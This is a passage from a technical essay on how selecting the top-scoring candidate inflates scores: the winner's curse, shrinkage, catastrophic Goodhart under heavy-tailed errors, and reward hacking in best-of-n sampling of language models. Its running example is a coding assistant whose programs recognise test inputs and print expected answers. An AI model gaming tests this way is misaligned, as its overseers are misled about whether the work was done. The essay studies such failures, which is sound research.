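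The overstatement is larger when the true effect is weak compared with the noise. Jiang, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse on estimates*, randomly divided data on 367,644 people into three groups, selected variants linked to body mass index in one of them, and repeated this 100 times. In the runs that selected them, variants that barely passed the threshold had estimates 1.5 to 5 times too large, compared with 1.1 to 1.25 times for strongly linked variants.

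### Bayesian shrinkage

Smith and Winkler correct the overstatement by treating each score as noisy evidence and combining it with what the chooser already knows about typical candidates. In the normal model, this adjustment, called *shrinkage*, replaces a score u with μ + λ(u − μ), which moves it toward the average. With equal variances and a mean of 0, a score of 3.55 becomes 1.77, and the expected overstatement disappears.

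The formula doesn't contain n, but a larger search produces higher scores, so the same λ removes more points. Auctions are different because rival bids are evidence about the same object's value. A bidder who beats 50 rivals learns that there were 50 lower estimates, and so should discount their own estimate more than if they had beaten two.

Shrinkage often improves the forecast without changing the choice. If every program has the same λ, the program with the highest score also has the highest adjusted score, so the assistant submits it either way. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate and need not involve a bad decision. But the optimism can cause a bad decision later. Suppose the company ships any program that it believes has a true value above 3. If it takes the winner's score of 3.55 at face value, it will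 ship the program, although the expected true value is only 1.77.

Adjusting the scores can change which candidate to choose when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose true values have mean 5 and standard deviation 1. One program scores 8 on a thorough test suite with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and another scores 9 in a quick review with an error standard deviation of 2. The values of λ are 0.8 and 0.2, so the adjusted scores are 7.4 and 5.8. The first program is therefore the better choice, despite its lower raw score.

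*Embedded Agency* (2019) says that regressional Goodhart "seems like the easiest form of Goodhart to beat" and recommends Bayesian estimates, but adds that these estimates contain no new information about the true goal. They also require knowledge that the chooser may not have. In his notes, Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from, and a commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* had the same worry about the choice of prior.

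We can't estimate λ from the scores alone, because they show the variance of U, which is the sum of the variances of V and X, but not how much each contributes. A variance of 2 could be mostly value or mostly error. In genetics and online experiments, researchers can estimate the error variance from the number of people they tested. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the prompts given to AI systems, applies shrinkage to measured gains from deployment. The adjustment was substantial because the noise had a larger standard deviation than the true effects. Even with good error estimates, the results depend on the assumed distribution of true effects. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that selection may make this dependence worse. In a later version, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that adjusting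 the shrinkage separately for each experiment reduced bias even when some assumptions were badly wrong.

The developer of the coding assistant could try to measure the error by scoring each program twice, but this detects only errors that change between runs. Arbuzov stresses that the formula needs the variance of the whole error, including any part that stays the same between runs. Suppose value and error both have a standard deviation of 1, but repeated scoring reveals only noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The developer would attribute 1.75 of the total variance of 2 to true value, and predict that a winner with a score of 3.55 is worth 3.10 instead of 1.77. Adding more scorers may not help much. In Arbuzov's model, twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would. A more direct approach is to have people carefully assess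 a random sample of programs and compare their assessments with the scores.

The chooser also needs to know the shape of the error distribution. Programs that recognize the test inputs can be far more common than they would be if errors were normally distributed. Shrinking every score by the same factor would leave such a program in first place. When errors are heavy-tailed, the right discount can instead grow with the score.

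## What does selection pick out when scoring errors are heavy-tailed?

With normal errors, true value makes up a fixed share λ of a high score, however high the score is, but with heavy-tailed errors that share can shrink toward zero as the score rises. The difference comes from how a sum of two random parts becomes very large.

### How a sum gets large

If value v and error x are independent standard normal quantities that add up to 6, the density of a given split is proportional to e^(−v²/2) × e^(−x²/2). This is e^(−9) when both are 3 and e^(−18) when one is 6 and the other is 0, so the even split is about 8,100 times as likely. Normal value and error with equal variances therefore contribute equally to the winner's score.

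With power-law parts, by contrast, a large sum usually comes from one large part. If two parts each have a tail exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1, then in about 98.5 percent of cases where their sum exceeds 100, one part is below 10 and the other supplies more than nine tenths of the total. The probability that both parts exceed 50 is 1 in 6.25 million (1 in 2,500 for each), while the probability that a single part exceeds 99 is about 1 in 9,800.

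The exponential distribution is the boundary between light and heavy tails. If value v and error x have densities e^(−v) and e^(−x), the product of the densities depends only on the total v + x, so every split of a given total is equally likely.

Probability theorists call the power-law pattern the *single-big-jump principle*. When a sum of heavy-tailed parts is large, the reason is usually that one part is huge. *The principle of a single big jump*, a paper on random walks, calls this a "folklore fact". The blog post *single big jump principle* (2011) concludes from it that total progress over many heavy-tailed steps is about as good as the best step, but says this is false for thin tails.

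The principle holds exactly, in the limit, for *subexponential* distributions. A distribution is subexponential if, for two independent draws X₁ and X₂,

Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X₁ > x) → 2 as x grows.

The limit is 2 because either of the two draws could be the huge one. For the power law above, the ratio is already 2.08 at x = 100. For the exponential distribution it is 1 + x, which grows without bound. For the standard normal it is about 74 at x = 4 and also keeps growing, because a high total is much more likely to come from two medium draws than from one extreme draw.

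According to *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011), Čistjakov showed in 1964 that subexponential distributions are a subclass of the heavy-tailed ones. Some heavy-tailed distributions are not subexponential, such as the distribution of a prize that equals 2^k with probability 2^(−k) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Power laws and the log-normal are subexponential, and *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) gives stretched exponentials with an exponent below 1 as another example. A scorer's errors can therefore follow the single big jump principle even if their maximum has a Gumbel limit.

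Heavy tails and single big jumps do not always occur together. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) shows that one part can dominate a large sum even for some distributions that are not heavy-tailed. Dependence between the parts can also prevent a single big jump. If two parts are always equal, for example, they contribute equally to every total, however heavy their tails. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) studies how much dependence there can be while the single-big-jump principle still holds.

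### When selection stops helping

If the error X has a much heavier tail than the true value V, an extreme score U = V + X almost always combines a very large error with an ordinary true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a theorem about selection based on this idea. Its first four theorems concern training with a penalty for moving away from the original model, while Theorems 5 and 6 concern keeping only candidates that score above a threshold t.

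Theorem 5 assumes that V and X are independent, and that:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Formally, t^p × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) goes to zero for some p above 1.

The average true value of the candidates that pass then returns to the average of an unselected candidate:

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t grows.

The proof starts by treating selection as a reweighting of candidates. A candidate with true value v passes the threshold t if its error X is at least t − v, so its weight relative to a candidate with true value 0 is Pr(X > t − v) / Pr(X > t). If the errors have a tail exponent of 2 and the threshold is 10, a candidate with v = 3 needs an error of 7 instead of 10 and is about twice as likely to pass as a candidate with v = 0. At a threshold of 100, it needs 97 instead of 100 and is only 6 percent more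 likely to pass. At a threshold of 1,000, the advantage is 0.6 percent. The tail of the errors is so flat at that distance that ordinary differences in quality have almost no effect on who passes.

That argument covers ordinary values of v. The rest of the proof shows that other values contribute almost nothing to the average. Very low values are rare and become rarer under selection. Cases where value and error are both moderately large are negligible by the single-big-jump principle, and cases where the true value is close to or above t are negligible because V has a much lighter tail than the error.

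The extra factor of t in the third condition matters because candidates that pass on true value alone have true values of about t, so they can raise the average even when they are rare. For two power laws, the condition requires the tail exponent of V to be more than 1 above that of X. Suppose instead that the exponents are 2.5 for value and 2 for error, with a minimum of 1 for both. At a threshold of 10,000, only about one passing candidate in a hundred passes on true value alone. Those candidates have true values above 10,000, so the average over all passing candidates is above 100. As the threshold rises further, their share goes to zero while the average true value goes to infinity.

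The proofs first appeared in May 2023 in the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* and its technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that the argument is symmetric. If true value has the much heavier tail, an extreme score is almost always due to true value, and the error returns to its average. If the two tails are identical, about half of extreme scores are due to value and half to error. So heavy tails do harm only when the error's tail is heavier than true value's.

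### When selection keeps helping

Theorem 6 also assumes that V and X are independent, but its errors have a tail that falls faster than any exponential:

Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

Normal errors satisfy this condition. If V also has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average true value of the candidates that pass grows without limit as the threshold rises, whatever kind of tail V has.

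The proof compares candidates whose true value is below 5 with candidates whose true value is above 6. To pass the threshold t, the first group needs an error above t − 5, while an error above t − 6 is enough for the second. Under the theorem's condition, the larger error becomes negligibly likely relative to the smaller one as t rises, so almost all candidates that pass a high enough threshold have a true value above 5. The same argument works for any other level, such as 50 or 500, so the average true value of the candidates that pass grows without bound. Theorem 6 extends the result of Gao and colleagues by dropping its assumptions of normal true value and small, bounded errors.

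Exponential errors fall between the two theorems. Each extra unit of true value multiplies the chance of passing by the same factor, which is e when the errors have mean 1. If true value is standard normal, a factor of e raises the average true value of the selected items from 0 to 1, and stricter selection raises it no further.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reach a similar division by asking whether score and true value remain correlated among the top candidates. In most of their cases, true value is uniform between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, average true value rises to a plateau and the correlation becomes exactly zero, which they call the weak Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, average true value rises, falls sharply and returns to its unselected mean, while the correlation among the top candidates is negative. They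 call this the strong law. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* later uses "strong" differently, for cases where true value falls to its minimum.

The two papers' results seem to conflict when true value and error both follow power laws. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation turns negative whenever the error has the heavier tail. But the constant in their formula changes sign when the exponents are less than 1 apart, so the correlation stays positive in that range, which agrees with the third condition of Theorem 5.

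They could not solve the case of log-normal errors. Their numerical results show true value rising, falling and then rising again to a new high, but they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Whether or not those results are right, Theorem 5 implies that true value eventually returns to its mean, because the log-normal is subexponential and a uniform true value has no tail.

### Failure to improve

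*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* introduced the name *catastrophic Goodhart* for the outcome in Theorem 5, where selection yields no more true value on average than not selecting at all. The search is useless, but it doesn't cause the disaster that the name suggests. If a coding assistant in this position writes a million programs and submits the one with the highest score, that program is on average no better than its first attempt.

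When error and true value are independent, selection also can't lower the average true value below that of the unselected candidates. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a short proof. For any fixed error x, a candidate passes the threshold t only if its true value is above t − x, and removing only the lowest values can't reduce an average. Since this is true for every x, it is true overall. The same reasoning covers best-of-n selection, because for a fixed error a more valuable candidate is more likely to win.

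The proof of Theorem 5 also shows that the weights of all ordinary candidates become equal, so the whole distribution of the winner's true value, not just its average, approaches that of a random draw. If one program in 10,000 would delete the customer list, the chance that the winner would do so approaches one in 10,000. Extreme selection on independent heavy-tailed errors therefore does not support the fear that hard optimization produces drastic outcomes. It can still cause harm indirectly if someone trusts the score and gives the program a job that only an excellent program could do safely.

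The 2023 post considers using an AI system that might be untrustworthy to produce safety research, by generating random documents and keeping those that people rate highly. If human rating errors have a much heavier tail than research quality, strong selection returns documents no better than random ones, which would be useless for this purpose. The post concludes that anyone with such a plan should have a reason to expect light-tailed rating errors, or a reason why the model does not apply.

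### How many candidates does it take?

Both theorems describe limits, which can be irrelevant at any number of candidates a company could afford. Whether they matter depends on how common large errors are.

Suppose true value is standard normal and the scorer is exactly right about 99 percent of programs. Across all programs, the error exceeds x with probability 0.01/x², for x of at least 1. The normal tail and the error tail cross near a score of 3.1, where each has a probability of about 1 in 1,000. A high true value is the more likely way to exceed a score below the crossing, and a large error is the more likely way to exceed a score above it. If errors are a hundred times rarer, with probability 0.0001/x², the tails cross near 4.4, where each accounts for about one candidate in 190,000.

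The table gives the winner's expected true value, from numerical integration.

| Candidates n | No errors | Error tail 0.01/x² | Error tail 0.0001/x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 0.08 | 2.6 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

With the more common errors, the best search uses a little over a hundred candidates. At 1,000 candidates, about three-quarters of winners have an error in their score, and the expected true value is lower than for a search over ten. The limit therefore matters even at modest n, although the scorer is right 99 percent of the time. With the rarer errors, it is still worth searching over 10,000 candidates, but a search over a million is mostly wasted.

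The crossing point is only a rough guide, because the decline starts well before it. A moderate error, smaller than the best true value, is enough to put a fairly good program ahead of a better one, and moderate errors are more common than large ones.

Formulas for crossings can also be inaccurate. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada derive a leading-order estimate for correct and incorrect answers whose scores are both normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. By their estimate, the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at about n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)). For the earlier example with means of 2 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this gives about 3,000 programs of each kind. But the average best scores become equal at nearly 20,000, because √(2 ln n), which the formula uses for the average maximum of n standard normal scores, is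 too high.

Simulations with other distributions also show declines at modest n. Kwa and colleagues gave true value a standard deviation of 2, and error a standard deviation of 1 wherever possible, then ran 100 searches at each of many sizes up to 65,536 candidates. With normal errors, the selected candidate's true value kept rising as n grew. They also paired each of three heavy-tailed error distributions, the log-normal and Student's t with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, with two distributions of true value. Student's t has power-law tails, with a tail exponent equal to its degrees of freedom. In five of these six combinations, true value peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked only near the largest sizes. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail exponent is 0.5, selection did not clearly improve true value at any n.

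Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, ran larger simulations with a bounded true value and searches over up to 512 candidates. For Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true value peaked and then fell at every level of correlation they tried. With 10 degrees of freedom the results were borderline, and with 30 true value was still rising at 512 candidates. For all of these errors, true value eventually returns to the average as the number of candidates n grows. The return roughly follows n^(−1/α), where α is the tail exponent, so it is slower for lighter tails. At 512 candidates that factor is 0.08 for an exponent of 2.5 and 0.81 for an exponent of 30. An error distribution can therefore be formally heavy-tailed but harmless in any practical search.

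El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a much stricter rule of thumb for power-law errors, which is to keep at least a fraction of candidates equal to the error's standard deviation divided by that of true value. For a correlation of 0.99 between score and true value, that means keeping at least the top 14 percent, or taking the best of about seven. The rule comes from an example in which true value is uniformly distributed, so selection has little left to gain once it reaches the top of the range. In another of their examples, true value has a power-law tail that is lighter than the error's. The decline then begins only when selection keeps about one candidate in four million, whereas the rule sets the limit at one in 256.

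*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* bounds how fast the best score grows, but that bound does not protect true value either. Errors with stretched-exponential tails can still be subexponential, and true value can then return to its average while the score climbs slowly.

### A rare fault of fixed size

Even errors that aren't heavy-tailed can ruin a search of realistic size. In a second example, true value is standard normal and every score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5. One program in 1,000, regardless of its true value, also triggers a fault in the scorer that adds 10 points.

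| Candidates n | Chance that at least one triggers the fault | Winner's expected true value | The same without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | 2.9 | 4.3 |

A program that triggers the fault almost always wins. With 1,000 candidates there is often exactly one such program, so it wins regardless of its quality, and its expected true value is 0. With 10,000 candidates there are about ten. All of them get the same 10 extra points, so the one with the highest ordinary score wins, as in a best-of-ten search. A million candidates give about a thousand of these programs, so the winner is about as good as the winner of a fault-free search over a thousand. True value does recover as the search grows, but matching a fault-free search takes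 a thousand times as many candidates.

The errors in this example satisfy the condition of Theorem 6, since a distribution with two normal humps still has a normal tail. True value eventually grows without limit, as the theorem requires, but it falls by more than half between about 150 and 2,500 candidates. A light tail guarantees that true value will rise as candidates are added only when their number is already very large.

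Gui and colleagues give a condition under which the winner's expected true value never falls as n grows. The errors must be independent of a bounded true value, and the logarithm of their density must be concave, meaning that its graph never bends upward. Normal and exponential errors meet this condition. The fault violates it because it adds a second hump to the density.

They also prove that the winner's average true value can change direction, as n grows, no more often than expected true value does as the score rises. In this example, expected true value changes direction twice as the score rises. A program that scores 5 has an expected true value of 4. A program that scores 7 has almost certainly triggered the fault and would have scored −3 without it, so its expected true value is −2.4. At higher scores, expected true value rises again, reaching 2.4 at a score of 13. At some scores,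 therefore, a program is worse on average than a random one, although the winner of a search never is.

Small searches reveal little of such a fault. Gui and colleagues show that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the expected true value of the winner among n candidates by at most nδ times the range of possible values, so a one-in-1,000 defect has little effect until n approaches 1,000. A developer who measured true value at 10 candidates and again at 100 would see it rise from 1.4 to 2.0, and might reasonably decide to search 3,000.

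## What changes when errors depend on the candidate?

In the example of the one-in-1,000 fault, a program's chance of triggering the fault didn't depend on its quality. That is unrealistic for the coding assistant. A program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected answers doesn't merge customer lists at all, so it has a large error and no true value for the same reason. Independence would require such tricks to be as common among good programs as among worthless ones.

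When errors depend on the candidate, light-tailed errors no longer ensure that enough selection raises true value. The winner can even be worse on average than a random candidate.

### The criticism of the 2023 theorems

A review under the 2023 post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* called its independence assumption implausible. The reviewer argued that people choose a proxy because it works in ordinary circumstances, and that elsewhere it may be unrelated or opposed to what they want. A smiling face usually indicates a happy person, but not in a world with more lifeless copies of smiling people than real ones. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer did not expect errors like these to behave like random noise.

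The post assumes independence to show that selection can fail even when error and value are unrelated, according to its authors' replies to other commenters. They could not think of a simple enough assumption about dependence, and one of them considered failures outside ordinary circumstances more important overall. They also defended independence as a toy model, arguing that some features of a plan raise its rating because they make the plan better, while others, such as an optimistic tone, raise it for no good reason, and the two kinds might be roughly unrelated. This defence works better for accidental features like tone than for a program that scores well because it has abandoned the task.

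In their later paper, Kwa and colleagues accept that real reward models probably violate independence. The reward models they examined had light-tailed scores, yet Gao and colleagues had found that true value falls under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues use the dependence to explain the fall, proposing that answers with large errors may have features that people actively dislike. They also mention that the models in the earlier experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors, which would account for it without any dependence.

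### A scorer that is exactly right about the best candidates

Independence can't be replaced with the weaker assumption that, at every level of true value, the errors average zero and have light tails. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true value V is standard normal. If V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise the error is zero, so the scorer is exactly right about the best and worst candidates.

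The table compares this scorer with one whose errors have variance 4 for every candidate. Each entry is the average true value of the candidates that score above the threshold.

| Threshold | Errors only when V is between −1 and 1 | Same errors for all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 3.5 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 20 |

A candidate scored without error needs a true value above 10 to score above 10, which is practically impossible. A mediocre candidate needs an error of about 10, or five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. Nearly all high scorers are therefore mediocre. When every candidate's score has errors, good candidates can also score above 10, and they need smaller errors to do so. The scorer that makes errors on only some candidates is therefore much worse for strong selection, even though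 it is more accurate.

Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the middle column as 0, but it is 1. Among the mediocre candidates, those with a true value near 1 need slightly smaller errors to pass than the rest, and at extreme thresholds this advantage determines which of them pass. Their conclusion still stands, because selection can't raise the average above 1 in the limit, while independent errors of the same size would let it rise indefinitely. The damage also appears early, since the value of 0.31 occurs at a threshold that about one candidate in 32 passes.

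A stronger condition, that no error exceeds ε in either direction, protects true value even without independence. The winner's true value is then at most 2ε below that of the best candidate in the search, because the scorer can underrate the best candidate by at most ε and overrate the winner by at most ε. But the condition must hold for every candidate the search might produce, including manipulative ones, and a small average error on ordinary candidates does not establish that.

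### Correlated normal errors

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the independence assumption in two worked cases and sorts the possible outcomes of extreme selection into three types. In the *benign* case, the score stops being correlated with true value among the top candidates, but average true value still rises to its maximum. In the *weak* case, average true value stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the *strong* case, it falls to its minimum.

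The first case has jointly normal value and error with variances a and b and covariance c. The average true value of candidates that score above a high threshold m is then about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The outcome is benign if true value has the larger variance, which makes a + c positive. In the counterexample of Kwa and colleagues, value and error are both light-tailed and the outcome is weak, so the conclusion in the paper's abstract that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect in the light-tailed case is too general.

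The result can also fail without heavy tails, when errors are normal and have a larger variance than true value. Take a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, so that the scorer tends to overrate bad programs and underrate good ones. The formula gives −m/4, so expected true value falls without limit as the threshold rises. The winner among a thousand such programs has an expected true value of −1.15, compared with 0 for a random program. This failure is easy to notice because a + c is the covariance between score and true value over all candidates. If it is negative, even a best-of-two search does harm, and a modest sample of carefully checked programs would reveal the problem. Jointly normal errors can't produce the more deceptive pattern in which a search helps at first and does harm later.

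Dependence can also help. The paper finds that negative covariance between true value and error raises the expected true value of candidates that score above a given threshold. If the scorer underrates good programs, a program that still scores highly must be very good. But best-of-n fixes the number of candidates rather than the threshold, and negative covariance then usually lowers the expected true value of the selected candidate. The table uses a true value with standard deviation 1 and an error with standard deviation 0.5.

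| Correlation of value and error | True value per point of score | Winner's score, n = 1,000 | Winner's true value, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.94 | 2.99 | 2.81 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| +0.4 | 0.73 | 4.16 | 3.03 |

When errors are positively correlated with true quality, the scores are more inflated, but they also exaggerate real differences between programs, so the best programs are easier to identify despite the noise.

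In an extreme case, heavy-tailed errors do no harm. Suppose the true value V is normal and the score is e^V. The error, e^V − V, is heavy-tailed because e^V is log-normal. But the score ranks every program correctly, so the winner is always the best program in the search. The theorem on heavy-tailed errors doesn't apply because the error depends entirely on the true value.

### When the worst candidates have the largest errors

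The second case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* has the opposite dependence, with larger errors tending to go to candidates with lower true value. True value is exponential with mean 1 and minimum 0, and the error over all candidates has a power-law tail with exponent α. Candidates above a high threshold m have an average true value proportional to m^(−α). With α = 2 and a minimum error of 1, the average above a threshold of 100 is about 0.0001, compared with 1 for an unselected candidate. This is a strong Goodhart effect, which independent errors can never produce.

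The paper stresses that true value falls faster here when tails are lighter, since a larger α means a steeper decline in m. As with the correlated normals, this depends on comparing equal thresholds. The share of candidates above a high threshold m is also proportional to m^(−α), with the same constant as their average true value. Keeping the top one in n therefore leaves an average true value of about 1/n for any α, once n is large enough.

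When large errors produce nearly all the top scores, the winner's true value depends mostly on how good the candidates with very large errors are. If errors are independent of true value, these candidates are as good as any others on average, so the winner's expected true value returns to the ordinary average. If they are programs that cheat, it falls toward the value of a cheating program. If they are excellent programs that the scorer overrates, selection works well. We can't tell these cases apart from the tail of the errors alone.

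### Correct and incorrect answers as two distributions

Many tasks have answers that are either right or wrong, which lets researchers measure how errors depend on the candidate. Yano and Ishibashi model best-of-n selection as a comparison between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If correct answers have a true value of 1 and incorrect answers 0, independent errors would give the two groups score distributions of the same shape, one shifted relative to the other. A difference in spread between the groups therefore means that the errors depend on whether the answer is correct.

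The outcome of a very small search depends on direct comparisons. With two candidates, selection matters only if one is correct and the other is not, so accuracy improves from n = 1 to n = 2 if the correct one outscores the incorrect one more than half the time. In a very large search the upper tails decide. For normal scores, the group with the larger standard deviation eventually wins almost every time, and the means matter only if the standard deviations are equal. This gives four phases:

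| | Correct answers have the wider spread | Incorrect answers have the wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers have the higher mean** | Accuracy rises toward 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls toward 0% |
| **Incorrect answers have the higher mean** | Accuracy falls, then rises toward 100% | Accuracy falls toward 0% |

Yano and Ishibashi call the top right phase reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses that name when true reward rises and then falls, and uses "reward grokking" when it falls and then rises. It proves that, under certain conditions, average true reward changes direction at most once as the search grows. Those conditions exclude cases like the counterexample where the best candidates have accurate scores and true value rises, falls and rises again.

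Even in the favourable phases, accuracy improves slowly with more answers when the scorer is imperfect. With a perfect checker, a search over n answers fails only if none is correct, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially in n. If an imperfect scorer gives normally distributed scores, and the standard deviation for correct answers is r times that for incorrect ones, with r above 1, the failure rate falls roughly like n^(−(r² − 1)), apart from factors that change more slowly. When r is 1.2, generating ten times as many answers reduces this power-law factor by a factor of only about 2.8.

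### When the incorrect answers catch up

In the reward-hacking phase, the crossing formula given earlier estimates the turnover:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones. The turnover n* is about 260 if the means are 1 apart and about 4.5 billion if they are 2 apart. Doubling the gap between the means quadruples the exponent in n*, so a moderate improvement in a scorer can move the turnover from a routine search to one too large for anyone to run.

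As before, the formula puts the crossing too early. The average best scores of the two groups become equal at about 1,400 answers of each kind in the first case and more than 40 billion in the second. The formula also doesn't give the number of answers at which accuracy peaks. If half of all answers are correct and the means are 1 apart, numerical integration gives an accuracy of 50 percent for one answer, about 71 percent for 10 to 20, 64 percent for 260, 58 percent for 1,000 and 14 percent for a million. Accuracy therefore peaks at less than a tenth of n*. Yano and Ishibashi describe n* as a crossover scale and not the exact optimum, although they report that it matched the best n well in their synthetic tests.

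The decline starts early because the highest-scoring answers are less likely to be correct than some lower-scoring ones. In this example, an answer that scores 2.4 has a 73 percent chance of being correct. The chance falls to about 50 percent at a score of 4.6 and to 17 percent at 6.

### Measurements on real answers

Yano and Ishibashi tested the theory on 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pairing. The problems cover school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models scored the answers, and for each search size the team simulated 1,000 searches by drawing from those 10,000 answers.

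Their table gives the means and variances of scores from the six reward models on three sets of mathematics answers. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18 combinations, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. Across individual problems, correct answers had the higher mean in 89 percent of cases. In 71 percent of cases, correct answers had the higher mean and incorrect answers had the larger variance. Under the normal model, reward hacking is therefore the usual phase.

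It's less clear that these cases would turn within a realistic search. The formula is extremely sensitive to small differences in spread, as the averages in the table illustrate. For the reward model RAMO on grade-school problems, the means differ by 1.2 and the variances are 0.49 and 1.4, so n* is about 22. For another reward model on competition problems, the variances are 2.3 and 2.5, and n* has more than 40 digits.

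Variance is also an imperfect measure of the upper tail, because it reflects unusually low scores as well as high ones. In 12 of the 18 combinations, the incorrect answers had a shorter tail on the high side than on the low side. Much of their extra variance may come from answers that the reward model rightly rated as terrible, which a search never selects. Comparing the highest scores in each group would provide better evidence than comparing variances.

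### A rule for stopping early

Someone running a search doesn't know which answers are correct, so Yano and Ishibashi estimate the two groups from the scores alone. As answers arrive, their method fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores, treating the group with the higher mean as correct and the other as incorrect. The search stops once there are at least 32 answers, the lower-mean group has the wider spread, and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of answers so far.

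The table gives the percentage of correct selections for four of the reward models. Three are from the Skywork series, with their sizes given in billions of parameters, and one is from the Allen Institute for AI. The last three columns cover only the cases where reward hacking occurred.

| Reward model | All, n = 32 | All, n = 8,192 | All, with stopping | Hacking, n = 32 | Hacking, n = 8,192 | Hacking, with stopping |
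|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 32.6 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| Skywork 4B | 33.1 | 37.5 | 37.6 | 25.2 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Skywork 8B | 33.5 | 39.5 | 39.4 | 15.7 | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| Allen Institute 8B | 31.5 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 |

Over all problems, accuracy was still higher at 8,192 answers than at 32 for every one of these reward models. But the larger searches sharply lowered accuracy on one group of problems, by about three-quarters with the smallest Skywork model.

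The stopping rule saved 21 to 32 percent of the answers at the largest budget and had little effect on overall accuracy. On the hacking problems, it prevented only part of the loss in accuracy. Accuracy with stopping was well below that of a plain search over 32 answers, so the rule often stopped too late or not at all.

The rule's main weakness is that it assumes the higher-scoring group is correct. This was usually true for these reward models, but if the coding assistant's programs that recognize the test inputs formed their own high-scoring group, the rule would treat those cheating programs as correct. Yano and Ishibashi leave problems where incorrect answers score higher on average to future work.

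Scores alone don't show how much of a high score is error, so no method that uses only scores can fully solve this problem. Gui and colleagues instead use a sample of answers labelled correct or incorrect to measure how correctness varies among the top scores. Their measurement depends only on how the scorer ranks answers, so rescaling the scores doesn't affect it, but it requires someone to label the answers.

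If a second automatic test scores the winner, its errors should be unrelated to the first scorer's ratings, because a large search magnifies the effect of even a weak correlation. *The random analyst* (2026) studies this problem for researchers who search through many analyses using one criterion and then report a different quantity. If the selection score and the second test's error are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the winner's average error on the second test, measured in standard deviations of that error, is ρ times the average maximum of n standard normal draws, where n is the number of candidates searched. With a correlation of 0.1, the second test would overrate the winner among a thousand programs by 0.32 standard deviations on average, and the winner among a million by 0.49.

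## What happens when many candidates reach the maximum score?

Most of the scores discussed so far could keep rising as the search grew, but many real scorers have a maximum that ordinary candidates reach. A test suite passes or fails a program, a rating stops at five stars, and a rubric (a checklist for grading answers) gives full marks to anything that meets every item. Continuous scores in the Weibull limit family also have a maximum, but candidates approach it without tying. When a fixed share of candidates gets the maximum score, a search soon finds one, and further candidates can at best tie with it.

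### Why more candidates stop helping

Suppose 1 percent of the coding assistant's programs are correct and always pass the tests, and 2 percent of the wrong ones pass too. The assistant submits a random program from those that pass. Among 10,000 programs, about 100 correct ones and 198 wrong ones pass, so the submitted program is correct about a third of the time. Among ten programs, usually none passes. But if one does, its chance of being correct is still about a third, because that chance doesn't depend on how many programs the assistant wrote.

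Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for independent candidates and a random choice among those that pass. If a candidate passes with probability s, and is both correct and passing with probability a, the chance of submitting a correct one is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

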